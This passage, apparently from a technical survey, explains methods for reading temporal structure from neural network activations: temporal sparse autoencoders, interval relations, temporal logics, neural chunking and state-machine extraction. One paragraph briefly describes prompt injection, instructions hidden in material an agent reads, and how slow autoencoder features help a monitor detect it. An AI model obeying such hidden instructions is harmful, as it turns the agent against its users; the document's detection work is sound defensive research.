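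The researchers also tested whether the agents use the concept. In battles of three allied units against five enemies, the unmodified agents won all 10 test episodes. With p for Concept 2 fixed at 0, they won 1 in 10, and with p fixed at 1, they won 2 in 10. Ten episodes are too few to distinguish these two results, but the drop from winning every episode is too large to be chance. Since both fixed values hurt performance, the agents seem to depend on p changing during the battle. Fixing either of the two slots labelled as teammates had less effect, leaving the win rate at 0.80 or 0.90.

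This is good evidence that the agents depend on p, but poor evidence for the label. Agents would also lose if Concept 2 carried information about when to retreat, or if fixing p put the network into states that never occurred in training. The two vectors also continue to vary with the agent's history when p is fixed, so the intervention doesn't cleanly remove information about enemy 1. A sharper test would change p for a few steps while several enemies are close and record which ones the agents attack. If the label is right, the agents should treat enemy 1 differently and the other four much as before.

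### Switches between subgoals

Edges can also come from a part of the network that controls when to switch. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to visit coloured cells in a set order. The agent moves on a grid in one environment and controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in the other. The researchers first trained models to predict the next action of expert agents, without giving the models the colour each expert was heading for.

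Linear probes could partly read the current subgoal from the grid model's activations. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in early layers to about 50% around the middle of the model, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. A level taken from these probes would be wrong about half the time, and its edges would be unreliable. Some of this error is unavoidable, because an expert's first moves may not reveal where it is going. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the probes' confidence in the right subgoal grew as the model saw more moves, so even a good probe would detect a switch late.

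They then built controllers that steer the model by changing its activations halfway through the layers. With one controller per subgoal, switched on in the right order by the researchers, the model completed longer sequences than any in its training. In the next experiment, a second network, the metacontroller, had to produce the controllers itself, without subgoal labels. It holds a code z for the current controller and updates it with a gate β between 0 and 1:

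z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

where z̃_t is a newly proposed code. This is exponential smoothing with a weight that can change at every step. A gate near 0 keeps the old code and a gate near 1 replaces it immediately, so the network can hold a code steady for a long time and still switch without delay. Nothing in the training objective directly rewarded rare switches, yet the gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to near 1 when the subgoal changed.

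The researchers call the resulting division into subgoals "essentially perfect" and show three example trajectories from each environment, in which the switches coincide with the true boundaries. Estimating how often a switch is missing, unnecessary or a few steps off would require counting these errors over many trajectories. During this training, the metacontroller also had access to a summary of the whole sequence, including the future, so the results don't establish that a live monitor could find the boundaries as they happen.

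The alignment also depends on training. It appeared when the researchers kept the prediction model frozen, and only for some settings of the penalty that limits how much information the codes carry. When they trained both networks together, most settings produced a single switch at the start of the sequence, so the gate would have only one edge, unrelated to subgoals.

The codes do influence behaviour. Inserting a "go to blue" code partway through a run raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The effect is modest, so the label "go to blue" describes only a tendency.

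### Why edges are hard to read in language models

In language models, sparse autoencoder features tend to switch on and off from token to token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the training objective. An ordinary sparse autoencoder minimises a sum over tokens. Each term combines the error in rebuilding one token's activations with a penalty for using many features. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change the sum. In statistical terms, minimising this sum amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token.

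Language model activations violate this assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. They also found that activations vary in more independent directions later in a text, while the number of features the autoencoder activates stays the same on average. They prove that if this number is too small for the local variation, even very similar activations can get different sets of features. One feature then switches off and another switches on although the model's state has hardly changed, so the trace shows a falling edge and a rising edge that correspond to no event.

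Hysteresis doesn't help when a feature drops to zero, and a minimum duration removes short real events along with the flicker. Several groups have instead designed autoencoders that take time into account.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of the features for high-level content. An extra term in the training objective rewards these features for being similar on adjacent tokens and different between unrelated texts. The researchers took each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, and averaged over the features, so a lower score means smoother features. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the high-level features scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the corresponding features of a standard design called a Matryoshka autoencoder. Over all features the scores were closer,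 at 0.13 against 0.14, because the remaining features became rougher, so the method mainly separates slow-changing content from fast-changing content.

That measure is a poor guide to edges because a feature that jumps once at a real change of topic gets the same score as one that jumps on every second token, if their largest jumps are equal. A training term that rewards similarity between neighbours may also make real edges less sharp. Bhalla and colleagues provide more useful evidence from a test in which they joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin. The most active features showed clear transitions where one text ended and the next began. Some also continued to fire in later, unrelated passages, which the researchers attribute to the model retaining earlier context. The falling edge of those features therefore doesn't mark the end of a topic,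 though the rising edge still marks its start.

Lubana and colleagues use a different remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow component of the model's activations, while ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 0.35 and 0.37. In 50 synthetic stories with clearly marked events, the predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary autoencoder features showed little similarity in either case.

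This is evidence that the model's activations contain event boundaries that ordinary features obscure. But the stories were written to have clear boundaries, and similarity within an event doesn't measure how many tokens an estimated boundary is off by. The predictable part also involves many features, so it can suggest that something changed without there being a simple name for the change.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* specifies in advance which features should change slowly, whereas in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) training determines this. Luo et al. first showed that an ordinary feature's falling edge can be misleading, because the model's activations often keep pointing in the feature's direction for many tokens after the feature switches off. This persistence fades faster in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so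 it depends partly on the document's continuity.

Their autoencoder gives each feature j a state that follows the exponential smoothing rule with its own learned λ_j. Most features learned a small λ_j and depend mostly on the current token, while a few learned a large one and accumulate information over long stretches. Its reconstruction accuracy was competitive with that of standard autoencoders. A probe on the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

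Luo and colleagues also tested the method on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and changing them changed a monitor's judgement. But like any smoothed signal, they are poorly suited to dating the attack. The researchers cap λ_j at 0.999, and a feature at that limit would need about 690 tokens of constant activation to reach half its final level, and just as long to lose half of it afterwards. The autoencoder also computes an unsmoothed activation for each token, which is better for locating the edge. The smoothed state can then show how long the information lasts.

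How long an interval should last also depends on the layer. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a model's activations are at positions a given number of tokens apart. The similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers, both in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences and in Gemma 2 9B reading ordinary text. The artificial sentences came from a tree of hidden variables, each governing a known stretch of tokens, so the researchers could check directly whether persistent encodings of these variables explained the similarity. In layer 4, the encodings accounted for 55% to 95% of it, depending on the distance. Each variable's contribution disappeared where its stretch ended, at distances of 2, 4 and 8 tokens.

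The hidden variables in real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins. Layers whose features stayed active for longer also had longer-lasting similarity, and removing the persistent features reduced that similarity. These results are averages over many texts, so they can't show when a particular change happened, but they suggest that one minimum duration won't suit every layer. A rule that ignores intervals shorter than five tokens might remove only flicker from a deep layer but delete most of what the features detect in an early one.

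## Temporal patterns: order, overlap and delay

Levels, edges and trends each describe a single signal. The rule about the maze agent combines two units and a move, so it must also specify which interval came first, whether the intervals overlapped, and how long one took to follow the other. The memory unit m, with a cut at 0.5, is high at steps 3 to 10, and the junction unit j, with a cut at 0.6, is high at steps 10 and 11.

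### Allen's thirteen relations

In *Maintaining knowledge about temporal intervals* (1983), the computer scientist James Allen proposed thirteen relations between two intervals. Exactly one of them holds for any two intervals, and a program can identify it by comparing their starts and ends. In our example, m's interval runs from its rising edge at step m₁ = 3 to its falling edge at step m₂ = 11, and j's runs from j₁ = 10 to j₂ = 12.

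| Relation of m to j | Condition | Steps at which j would have to be high | With m and j exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| precedes | m₂ < j₁ | 12 | preceded by |
| meets | m₂ = j₁ | 11–12 | met by |
| overlaps | m₁ < j₁ < m₂ < j₂ | 10–11 (as recorded) | overlapped by |
| finished by | m₁ < j₁ and m₂ = j₂ | 9–10 | finishes |
| contains | m₁ < j₁ and j₂ < m₂ | 5–6 | during |
| started by | m₁ = j₁ and j₂ < m₂ | 3–5 | starts |
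| equals | m₁ = j₁ and m₂ = j₂ | 3–10 | equals |

In the recorded run, m overlaps j when each step counts as a stretch of time. If a program instead used the first and last high steps as endpoints with no duration, m would end at 10 and j would start at 10, so the program would report that m meets j.

Several of the conditions require two endpoints to be equal, so a small change in a cut can change the relation. With j's cut at 0.9, j is high only at step 11, and m meets j. With m's cut at 0.2, m stays high through step 11, and m is finished by j. The activations are the same in both cases, but a reader could take "meets" to mean that the agent drops the cue just as it detects the junction, and "finished by" to mean that it keeps the cue until it has left the junction.

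One repair is to treat endpoints at most one step apart as equal, but then two relations can hold at once. For example, m's end at 11 is one step from both j's start and j's end, so m meets j and is also finished by j. According to *Targeted Mining of Time-Interval Related Patterns* (2025), Papapetrou proposed a tolerance for noise, the KarmaLego algorithm also uses one, and the later VertTIRP algorithm defines the relations so that they stay unambiguous.

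Allen's relations also leave out the length of a delay. "m precedes j" is true whether j follows after 2 steps or 2,000.

### Mining frequent patterns, and finding them by chance

A researcher can look up the relation between two units in the table, but with hundreds of units, a program has to search for recurring patterns. It counts how often each candidate pattern occurs, which is called its support, and keeps the patterns whose support is above a threshold.

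The number of candidate patterns grows quickly with the number of intervals. Three intervals form three pairs, each with 13 possible relations, so there are 13³ = 2,197 combinations for every choice of three symbols. Many of these are impossible. For example, if A precedes B and B precedes C, then A must precede C. KarmaLego and VertTIRP both use this kind of reasoning to skip candidates.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain cells, whose brief spikes resemble rising edges. *Discovering Patterns in Multi-neuronal Spike Trains using the Frequent Episode Method* (Unnikrishnan, Patnaik and Sastry, 2007) describes a search for two kinds of pattern. A serial episode such as A → B → C requires the neurons to fire in that order, though others may fire in between. A parallel episode requires only that they all fire within a short time, in any order. With 50 neurons, there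 are 50⁵, or about 312 million, serial episodes of length five. The search stays manageable because A → B → C can't occur more often than A → B. The program therefore finds the frequent single events first, combines them into pairs, keeps the frequent pairs, and builds longer episodes from those in the same way.

When the delay between events is limited, a pattern can be common even though a shorter pattern within it is rare. For example, if B has to follow A within 5 milliseconds and C has to follow B within 5 milliseconds, A → B → C may be common while A → C is rare, because C always comes more than 5 milliseconds after A. The program therefore checks only the beginning and end of each longer pattern (here A → B and B → C).

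Unnikrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 26 neurons in which they knew the strong connections. A excited B, B excited both C and E, C excited D, and E excited F, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds at each connection. In 50 seconds the network produced about 25,000 spikes. When the program allowed delays of 4 to 6 milliseconds, it found four chains of length four:

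| Chain | Occurrences | Are all its links real connections? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | 597 | yes |
| A → B → E → F | 589 | yes |
| A → B → C → F | 530 | no |
| A → B → E → D | 530 | no |

C and E fire at almost the same time, so whatever follows one also follows the other. The false chains are nearly as frequent as the true ones, and no frequency threshold set in advance would reliably separate them. The delay limits also determined what the program found. With delays of 2 to 4 milliseconds it found no chains, and with delays under 2 milliseconds it found C before E and E before C about 400 times each. Activation traces have the same weakness, because m can rise before j in every run without influencing it.

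A large search also finds patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a researcher records ten runs of 100 units, and each unit has one rising edge per run, at random and unrelated times. There are 9,900 statements of the form "a rises before b", and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true in all ten runs. The search should therefore find about ten statements that hold in every run by chance. With 20 runs, the expected number falls below 0.01, but it rises again if the researcher also tries several cuts, delays and tolerances, because each adds candidates. One safeguard is to test the patterns on new runs. Another is the jitter method, which Unnikrishnan and colleagues adapt. The researcher shifts the spikes slightly at random and checks whether a pattern that depends on precise timing disappears.

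### From patterns to rules: temporal logic

A frequent pattern describes what often happened, whereas the rule about the maze agent claims that something always happens. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for such claims. It adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
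- φ U ψ: ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then.

Let M stand for "m is high", J for "j is high" and L for "the agent turns left". The rule "always, if j rises while m is high, the agent turns left in that step" becomes

G((¬J ∧ X(J ∧ M)) → X L)

The part before the arrow is true only at step 9, when j is low and about to go high while m is high. The formula therefore requires a left turn at step 10, and the agent turns left. The formula requires nothing at other steps, so the run satisfies the rule. This result again depends on j's cut. With a cut of 0.5, j would go high one step before the turn, and the run would violate the rule.

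A run in which j never rises also satisfies the formula, because the condition is never met. Even a thousand such runs would not test the rule, so a summary should include how often the condition occurred.

Logicians originally defined LTL for infinite sequences, but a recorded run has a last step, where "at the next step" has no obvious meaning. Ghosh and Neider count every "next" formula (X φ) as false there. Another convention has two versions of "next", one true at the last step and one false. A monitor watching a live run can reject an "always" claim after one violation and confirm an "eventually" claim once its condition holds. Otherwise, it can't settle either claim while the run continues.

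Nothing in LTL restricts M and J to activations. Researchers can also use it for an agent's observable actions alone.

### How nearly a statement is true

LTL needs symbols, so someone has to choose the cuts first. Signal temporal logic, or STL, puts the cuts and the time limits into the formula itself. "m is above 0.6 throughout steps 3 to 10" is written

G[3,10] (m > 0.6)

STL can also assign each statement a number, its robustness, which is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. The rules for computing it are short:

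- For "v > c" at step t, the robustness is v_t − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the steps in its window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

From step 3 to step 10, m is lowest at step 8, where it is 0.58. The robustness is therefore 0.58 − 0.6 = −0.02, so the statement is narrowly false. Lowering the cut to 0.4 raises the robustness to 0.18, so the statement would stay true as long as every value of m changed by less than 0.18.

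The same rules apply to delays. "Within 7 steps after the cue, j exceeds 0.6" has a robustness of 0.28, because j reaches 0.88 at step 10. If the limit is 6 steps, j peaks at 0.55 within the window, so the robustness is −0.05.

Robustness shows when a verdict depends on a tiny difference, which a plain "false" would not reveal. But "always" takes the minimum over the steps, so a single step determines the score. If m were 0.58 at every step from 3 to 10, the robustness would still be −0.02, so the score cannot distinguish a memory that is always slightly too weak from a strong one with a single dip. The score also depends on each signal's scale. In a statement that joins m, which ranges from 0 to 1, with a sparse autoencoder feature that ranges from 0 to 40, m will usually determine the result.

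### The objection that symbols discard uncertainty

A cut can give a probe's near-guess and its near-certainty the same symbol. Robustness records the distance from the cut, but it doesn't measure how much evidence there is. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, object that turning an agent's beliefs into true-or-false statements ignores its uncertainty. They replace each true-or-false symbol with an opinion made up of three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. From r observations in favour and s against, these are

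belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

where W is often 2. Take the statement that m stays above 0.6 while the agent remembers the cue. Steps 3 to 10 provide seven observations in favour and one against, so belief is 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. After step 3 alone, belief would be 0.33 and uncertainty 0.67. Ordinary LTL would have called the statement false because of the one dip.

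In Subjective LTL, "always" and "eventually" combine the opinions from successive steps. Adding up the evidence, as in this example, suits independent observations but exaggerates the confidence for successive activations, which aren't independent. The value of m is high at step 6 largely for the same reason it was high at step 5. Other ways of combining opinions measure whether a belief stays stable. Herd and colleagues let the user choose the method.

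Their approach delays the use of a threshold but still needs one, because the monitor can't give a verdict until the user decides how much belief is enough. The statement about m passes at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75. The logic also has no "until", and they illustrate it with a simple example. The logic was designed for agents that already have symbolic beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", so applying it to activations would require a trustworthy way to turn activations into opinions.

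Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, instead measure how similar formulas are. They trained a network to convert STL formulas into vectors so that formulas with similar behaviour get similar vectors. The vectors predict robustness accurately and can be converted back into formulas. Such a measure could help a miner treat "m > 0.50" and "m > 0.52" as nearly the same finding.

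### Learning formulas from examples

Researchers can generate formulas from example sequences instead of writing them by hand. Neider and Gavran's algorithm takes two sets of sequences and finds the smallest LTL formula that is true of every sequence in the first set and false of every sequence in the second. It expresses the question of whether a suitable formula of size n exists as a problem in true-or-false logic, then passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program built to solve such problems. In this kind of encoding, some variables determine which operator goes in each place in the formula, and others record whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each example. The algorithm searches for the smallest n for which the problem has a solution and reads the formula off that solution.

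In the maze, the first set could contain runs that end in a left turn and the second set runs that end in a right turn. If m goes high only in the first set, the algorithm may return F M ("m is high at some point"), which doesn't mention the junction. Suppose the researcher adds a run in which m goes high early but fades before the junction, and the agent turns right. This run rules out F M, so the algorithm has to find a larger formula, such as F(M ∧ J) ("m and j are both high at some point").

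The algorithm always finds a formula if it has enough time, because LTL can describe any finite set of sequences exactly. It would find one even if the runs were split into the two sets at random. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence unless the formula is short compared with the number of runs, or also fits new runs. Since the formula must fit every run, one mislabelled run can make it much longer.

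*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) shows how to choose further examples efficiently. The learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples so far, up to 5.1 million of them. It then picks two formulas that classify some sequence differently and asks a teacher for the correct classification. In tests on 36 target formulas, with a computer program as the teacher, the learner identified every target when it compared all the candidates. After ten initial sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could ask about any sequence, and 2.5 more when it could ask only about sequences possible in a given environment.

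The second number is smaller partly because the environment makes some formulas impossible to tell apart. If the cue always appears at step 3, "m rises at the cue" and "m rises at step 3" are true in exactly the same maze runs. A trained network is also a harder teacher to learn from than the one in the experiment, because its behaviour may not match any short formula.

Other methods also learn the cuts. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes TLINet, which trains an STL formula much like a neural network, adjusting the cuts, the time limits and the choice between "always" and "eventually". The formula's robustness is the score for its decision. *Guided by Stars* (2025) uses STL formulas to explain a time-series classifier, with a setting that controls the trade-off between shorter formulas and higher fidelity. Its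 explanations of whole classes use the training examples' true labels, to deliberately leave out the classifier's own biases. This would be a mistake in a summary of an agent, which has to predict the agent's errors too.

### Explaining a recurrent network by querying it

Ghosh and Neider used formula learning to explain recurrent networks that read a sequence of letters and accept or reject it. In their system, LEXR, a learner finds the smallest LTL formula that fits a set of examples, which is empty at first. A verifier then runs both the formula and the network on random sequences. If their results differ on a sequence, the verifier adds it to the examples and the learner finds a new formula. If the results match on the whole sample, LEXR returns the formula with a statistical guarantee based on the sample's size. The user can restrict the explanation to certain inputs, such as sequences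 that contain the letter b.

LEXR was tested on six small networks and compared with a method that extracts state machines. For a network trained to accept sequences containing an a, the query was about sequences that also contain a b. LEXR found the formula F a ∧ F b, "there is an a and there is a b", in about 13.5 seconds, with 100% accuracy. The state machines had 27 states on average, took 218 seconds and were 98.5% accurate.

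On a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, LEXR was 100% accurate for nine of twelve questions. For the other three, it always ran out of time, and its best formulas were only about 54% accurate. Some failures were to be expected, because no LTL formula can describe balanced parentheses nested to any depth. State machines also did better on one question about a network trained to accept sequences containing an a directly followed by a b. The question was about the sequences that also contain a c. LEXR ran out of time with a formula that was 57% accurate, while the state machines reached 99% with about 44 states.

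The most useful result came from a network trained on the rule that a b must directly follow every a. The network scored 100% on its test set, but the verifier found an error that the test had missed. The network accepted a long sequence that breaks the rule, with a c after one of the a's. LEXR therefore returned G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)) instead of the original rule. This formula is much harder to understand, although by Ghosh and Neider's count its size is 7, against 5 for the original rule, so size is only a rough measure of readability.

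These formulas describe the network's input-output behaviour, not its activations. Ghosh and Neider state that the formulas don't explain how the networks work internally. The symbols in the formulas are the letters the network reads, and the verifier needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers. For the maze agent, LEXR might produce "if the cue pointed left, the agent turns left", which doesn't mention m or j. The formula would be the same whether the agent kept the cue in m, in another unit or in its distance from the wall. To get formulas about activations, a researcher would have to give the learner recorded levels such as M and J, then use interventions to test whether the agent depends on them.

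### Neural chunking in small recurrent networks

Neural chunking starts from activations. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) propose in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* that a trained network's activations mirror the regularities in its training data, an idea they call the reflection hypothesis. If it is true, patterns that recur in the data should also recur in the hidden states, and a program could collect these hidden-state patterns in a dictionary.

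Their simplest experiments use a recurrent network with 12 hidden units that predicts the next letter in a sequence where the word ABCD recurs between stretches of E. To turn hidden states into symbols, the researchers cluster each unit's values separately and replace each value with the number of its nearest cluster. The state at one step becomes a string of 12 digits, such as 221103343111. In the examples they show, the digits run from 0 to 4, which would allow about 244 million strings, but the network uses few of them. Each of A, B, C and D corresponds to a single string, while E corresponds to at least a dozen.

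A table of these strings identified the current letter perfectly on test data. This is a weak test, because the network's update rule feeds the current letter straight into the hidden state. The many strings for E are more interesting because they suggest that the state also depends on earlier letters, though they could result from dividing the values too finely.

The program next joins strings into chunks. It counts which strings often follow each other, merges the most frequent pairs into new symbols, rewrites the sequence with them and repeats. It treats the most common string as background and doesn't merge it. This makes sense for the E's but could be harmful elsewhere. In the maze, the most common combination is "m high, j low", which lasts from step 3 to step 9. The program would discard the memory along the corridor as background and keep only what happens around the junction.

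Wu and colleagues then tested the states by grafting, which replaces the network's hidden state with one recorded in another situation. They first gave the network the state for A, B or C together with the next letter, B, C or D. The network predicted C, D or E, as expected. But C always follows B in this training sequence, so the new letter alone might have been enough to produce the prediction.

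In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then continued training on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins parts of two old ones. In one network, whenever the input was D, they grafted in the state that normally follows J and K, so that the network would predict L. During training, this network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other. Grafting only the input letters didn't help, so the hidden state must contain something that the letters don't provide. The experiment shows that a stored state can make the network continue an old word, but not that the network would learn to reuse its states by itself, because the researchers chose when to graft and which state to use.

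The dictionaries also changed with training and with the data. In one experiment the words were CDAB, AB and ABCD, so the right prediction after CD depended on the context. Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, and their chunks divided the sequence into about as many pieces as there were words. When the researchers built words out of shorter words, the number of chunks grew with the number of levels. However, the dictionary contained more entries than the true vocabulary. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may have several states for the same word, or that the clustering may use too many clusters. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of clusters would help distinguish these explanations.

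### Chunks in language models

The discrete method requires too much computation for the thousands of activations in each layer of a language model, so Wu and colleagues used two other methods for these models, neither of which merges symbols into longer sequences.

The first method, population averaging, needs labels. For a word such as "cheese", the researchers average a layer's activations over every occurrence of the word and keep the neurons that stay close to their average. The chunk counts as present if these neurons' activations lie within a certain distance of that average. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" detected the words with few errors in every layer. They did better than the most active sparse autoencoder features for the same words. This comparison gives the chunks an advantage, because they combine many neurons selected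 using labels, while the autoencoder features were tested singly and learned without labels.

The training and test texts were also very similar. Both are short essays praising cheesecake, and they share some phrases, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary writing. For the 100 most common English words, the researchers used more general texts and also tested three smaller models of different designs. In those tests, the method worked better for words with a specific meaning than for prepositions, possibly because a model represents a preposition differently in each context.

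Wu and colleagues also shifted the labels and found groups of neurons that indicate a word up to two tokens before or after it occurs, which amounts to a short delay. They then looked for a chunk that marks a typical plot, in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They extracted the chunk from 20 stories with this plot and 13 without it, and tested it on 33 new stories. It was active at the ends of sentences in stories that followed the plot but not in the others. This is closer to a temporal pattern than detecting a word is, but a single chunk for the whole plot doesn't show whether the model tracks the order of events.

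Grafting also worked in LLaMA-3. Setting the selected neurons to their "cheese" values made the model more likely to write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. So these neurons influence the output, but zeroing many of them may also disrupt other things the model uses them for. The researchers tested individual words this way, not sequences of chunks.

The second method, unsupervised chunk discovery, needs no labels. It learns 2,000 typical activation vectors for each layer and assigns every token to the most similar one. The researchers applied it to LLaMA-3's activations on Jane Austen's *Emma*, which turned the text into a sequence of symbols at each layer. Some symbols corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. But the researchers reported only the best match among 2,000 candidates for each part of speech, so some high correlations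 are likely by chance. The fit was also loose. In the tenth layer, the similarity between a token's activations and its assigned vector was typically around 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

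## State machines extracted from recurrent networks

A temporal formula covers only the situations it mentions. The rule about the maze agent, for example, predicts the turn at the junction but not what the agent does if a second cue appears in the corridor. A state machine covers every sequence of inputs, because it has a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. In a Moore machine, each state also has an output, which for an agent is its action, so anyone can follow the table through a sequence of inputs and find the predicted action at each step.

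A recurrent network resembles a state machine because its update rule h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) gives a next state for every state and input. But its states are lists of real numbers, so there can be infinitely many. Extraction produces a finite set of states. It divides the hidden states into regions, records which region follows which on each input, and then merges regions if the distinction between them doesn't affect the agent's future actions.

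### A machine for the maze

With a cut at 0.5 for m and 0.6 for j, the two levels divide the hidden states into four regions. With m's level first, the recorded run is in low-low at steps 1 and 2, high-low at steps 3 to 9, high-high at step 10, low-high at step 11 and low-low again at step 12. Suppose the input at each step is one of five symbols: corridor, left cue, right cue, junction, or arm (for the side passage after the turn). The run gives this table, without the right cue, which never occurs:

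| Region | Action | Next, on corridor | Next, on left cue | Next, on junction | Next, on arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low-low | forward | low-low | high-low | ? | ? |
| high-low | forward | high-low | ? | high-high | ? |
| high-high | turn left | ? | ? | ? | low-high |
| low-high | forward | ? | ? | ? | low-low |

The next stage is merging. Two states are equivalent if they have the same action and lead to equivalent states on every input. A question mark is compatible with anything, so a minimisation program can merge two states unless the recorded transitions force different actions later. Low-low, high-low and low-high never conflict, so they merge into one state. The resulting two-state machine turns left at the junction and goes forward everywhere else. It reproduces the run perfectly but has no memory of the cue, because the run contains no example of what the agent does without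 a left cue.

In a new run with a right cue, m stays low, j goes high at the junction and the agent turns right. At the junction, low-low now leads to a right turn and high-low to a left turn, so the two can't merge. But the region low-high now contains both the agent's state during the right turn and its state one step after the left turn, when it goes forward. A Moore machine allows only one action per state, so the partition has to split low-high, for example with a cut on a third unit.

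Merging reduces these five states to four. Three are "turning left", "turning right" and "left cue seen". The fourth covers both the corridor without a left cue and the arm after a turn. The program could equally have merged the arm with "left cue seen", because neither run shows what the agent would do at a second junction.

### Dividing the state space into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted machines from networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Their algorithm doesn't depend on recorded runs, because it explores the network directly:

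1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space into cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state the starting state of the machine.
3. From that hidden state, feed the network every possible symbol and note the cell in which each new hidden state lies.
4. When a cell appears for the first time, keep the hidden state that reached it as the cell's representative, and repeat step 3 from there.
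5. Stop when no new cells appear, then merge equivalent states.

Trying every symbol from every cell leaves no question marks in the table, but one hidden state has to represent its whole cell. In the maze, the state at step 3, when m is 0.71, would represent high-low. If m fell to 0.51 in a very long corridor and the agent then turned the wrong way, the machine would not show that error.

The number of cells is also a problem, because d units give q^d cells. With q = 2, eight units give 256 cells and 50 units give about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method with q = 2 on networks with 50 or more hidden values. After 1,000 seconds it hadn't produced a complete machine, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states. These partial machines covered almost no strings of 1,000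 symbols. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they did cover, but Weiss and colleagues point out that with so many cells, each hidden state may have had its own cell.

The result also depends on how the researcher divides the space. According to *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time*, a report version of Omlin and Giles's work, the algorithm can extract different machines from the same network that all agree with the training set. This agreement doesn't show that any of them corresponds to states the network really has.

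Clustering the hidden states gives fewer regions than a grid, but the user has to choose the number of clusters before extracting the state machine. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that the usual ways of keeping the computation manageable, such as limiting the number of clusters, may lower fidelity.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

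Weiss and colleagues extract a machine without fixing the partition in advance. They use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, in which a learner infers a machine by asking a teacher, here the trained network, two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either agrees or returns a counterexample, a string that the machine and the teacher classify differently.

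L* keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are continuations. Each entry records whether the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's continuation. Rows with the same entries count as the same state. Once every one-symbol extension of a row matches an existing row, L* proposes the machine that the table describes. A counterexample adds a new column, which separates states that L* had wrongly merged.

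In the maze example, the network accepts a string of inputs if the agent would turn left at a junction immediately after it. The network rejects the empty string and accepts a left cue, either alone or followed by a corridor step. L* therefore proposes two states, "left cue seen" and "no left cue seen". Suppose the agent's memory fades, so that it turns right if 40 or more corridor steps follow the cue. A counterexample with 40 steps would reveal this, but the exact machine then needs 41 states instead of two, because it has to count the steps since the cue.

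Extracting a state machine is much easier when the algorithm can query the network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. With membership and equivalence queries, L* needs time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

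A network can answer membership queries by reading the string, but it can't answer equivalence queries, since there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second machine, built from a partition of the hidden states:

1. Begin with all hidden states in one region.
2. Explore the network as Omlin and Giles did, and follow the proposed machine in parallel, noting which of its states goes with each region.
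3. If the network and the proposed machine classify a string differently, return that string as a counterexample.
4. If one region goes with two different states of the proposed machine, find a continuation that leads to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. Run the network on both strings with this continuation added.
5. If the network contradicts the proposed machine on either string, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so split the region and explore again.
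6. If no conflicts remain, accept the proposed machine.

The maze agent's low-high region would lead to a split at step 5. The agent goes forward in one case and turns right in the other, so the conflict comes from the partition, not the proposed machine.

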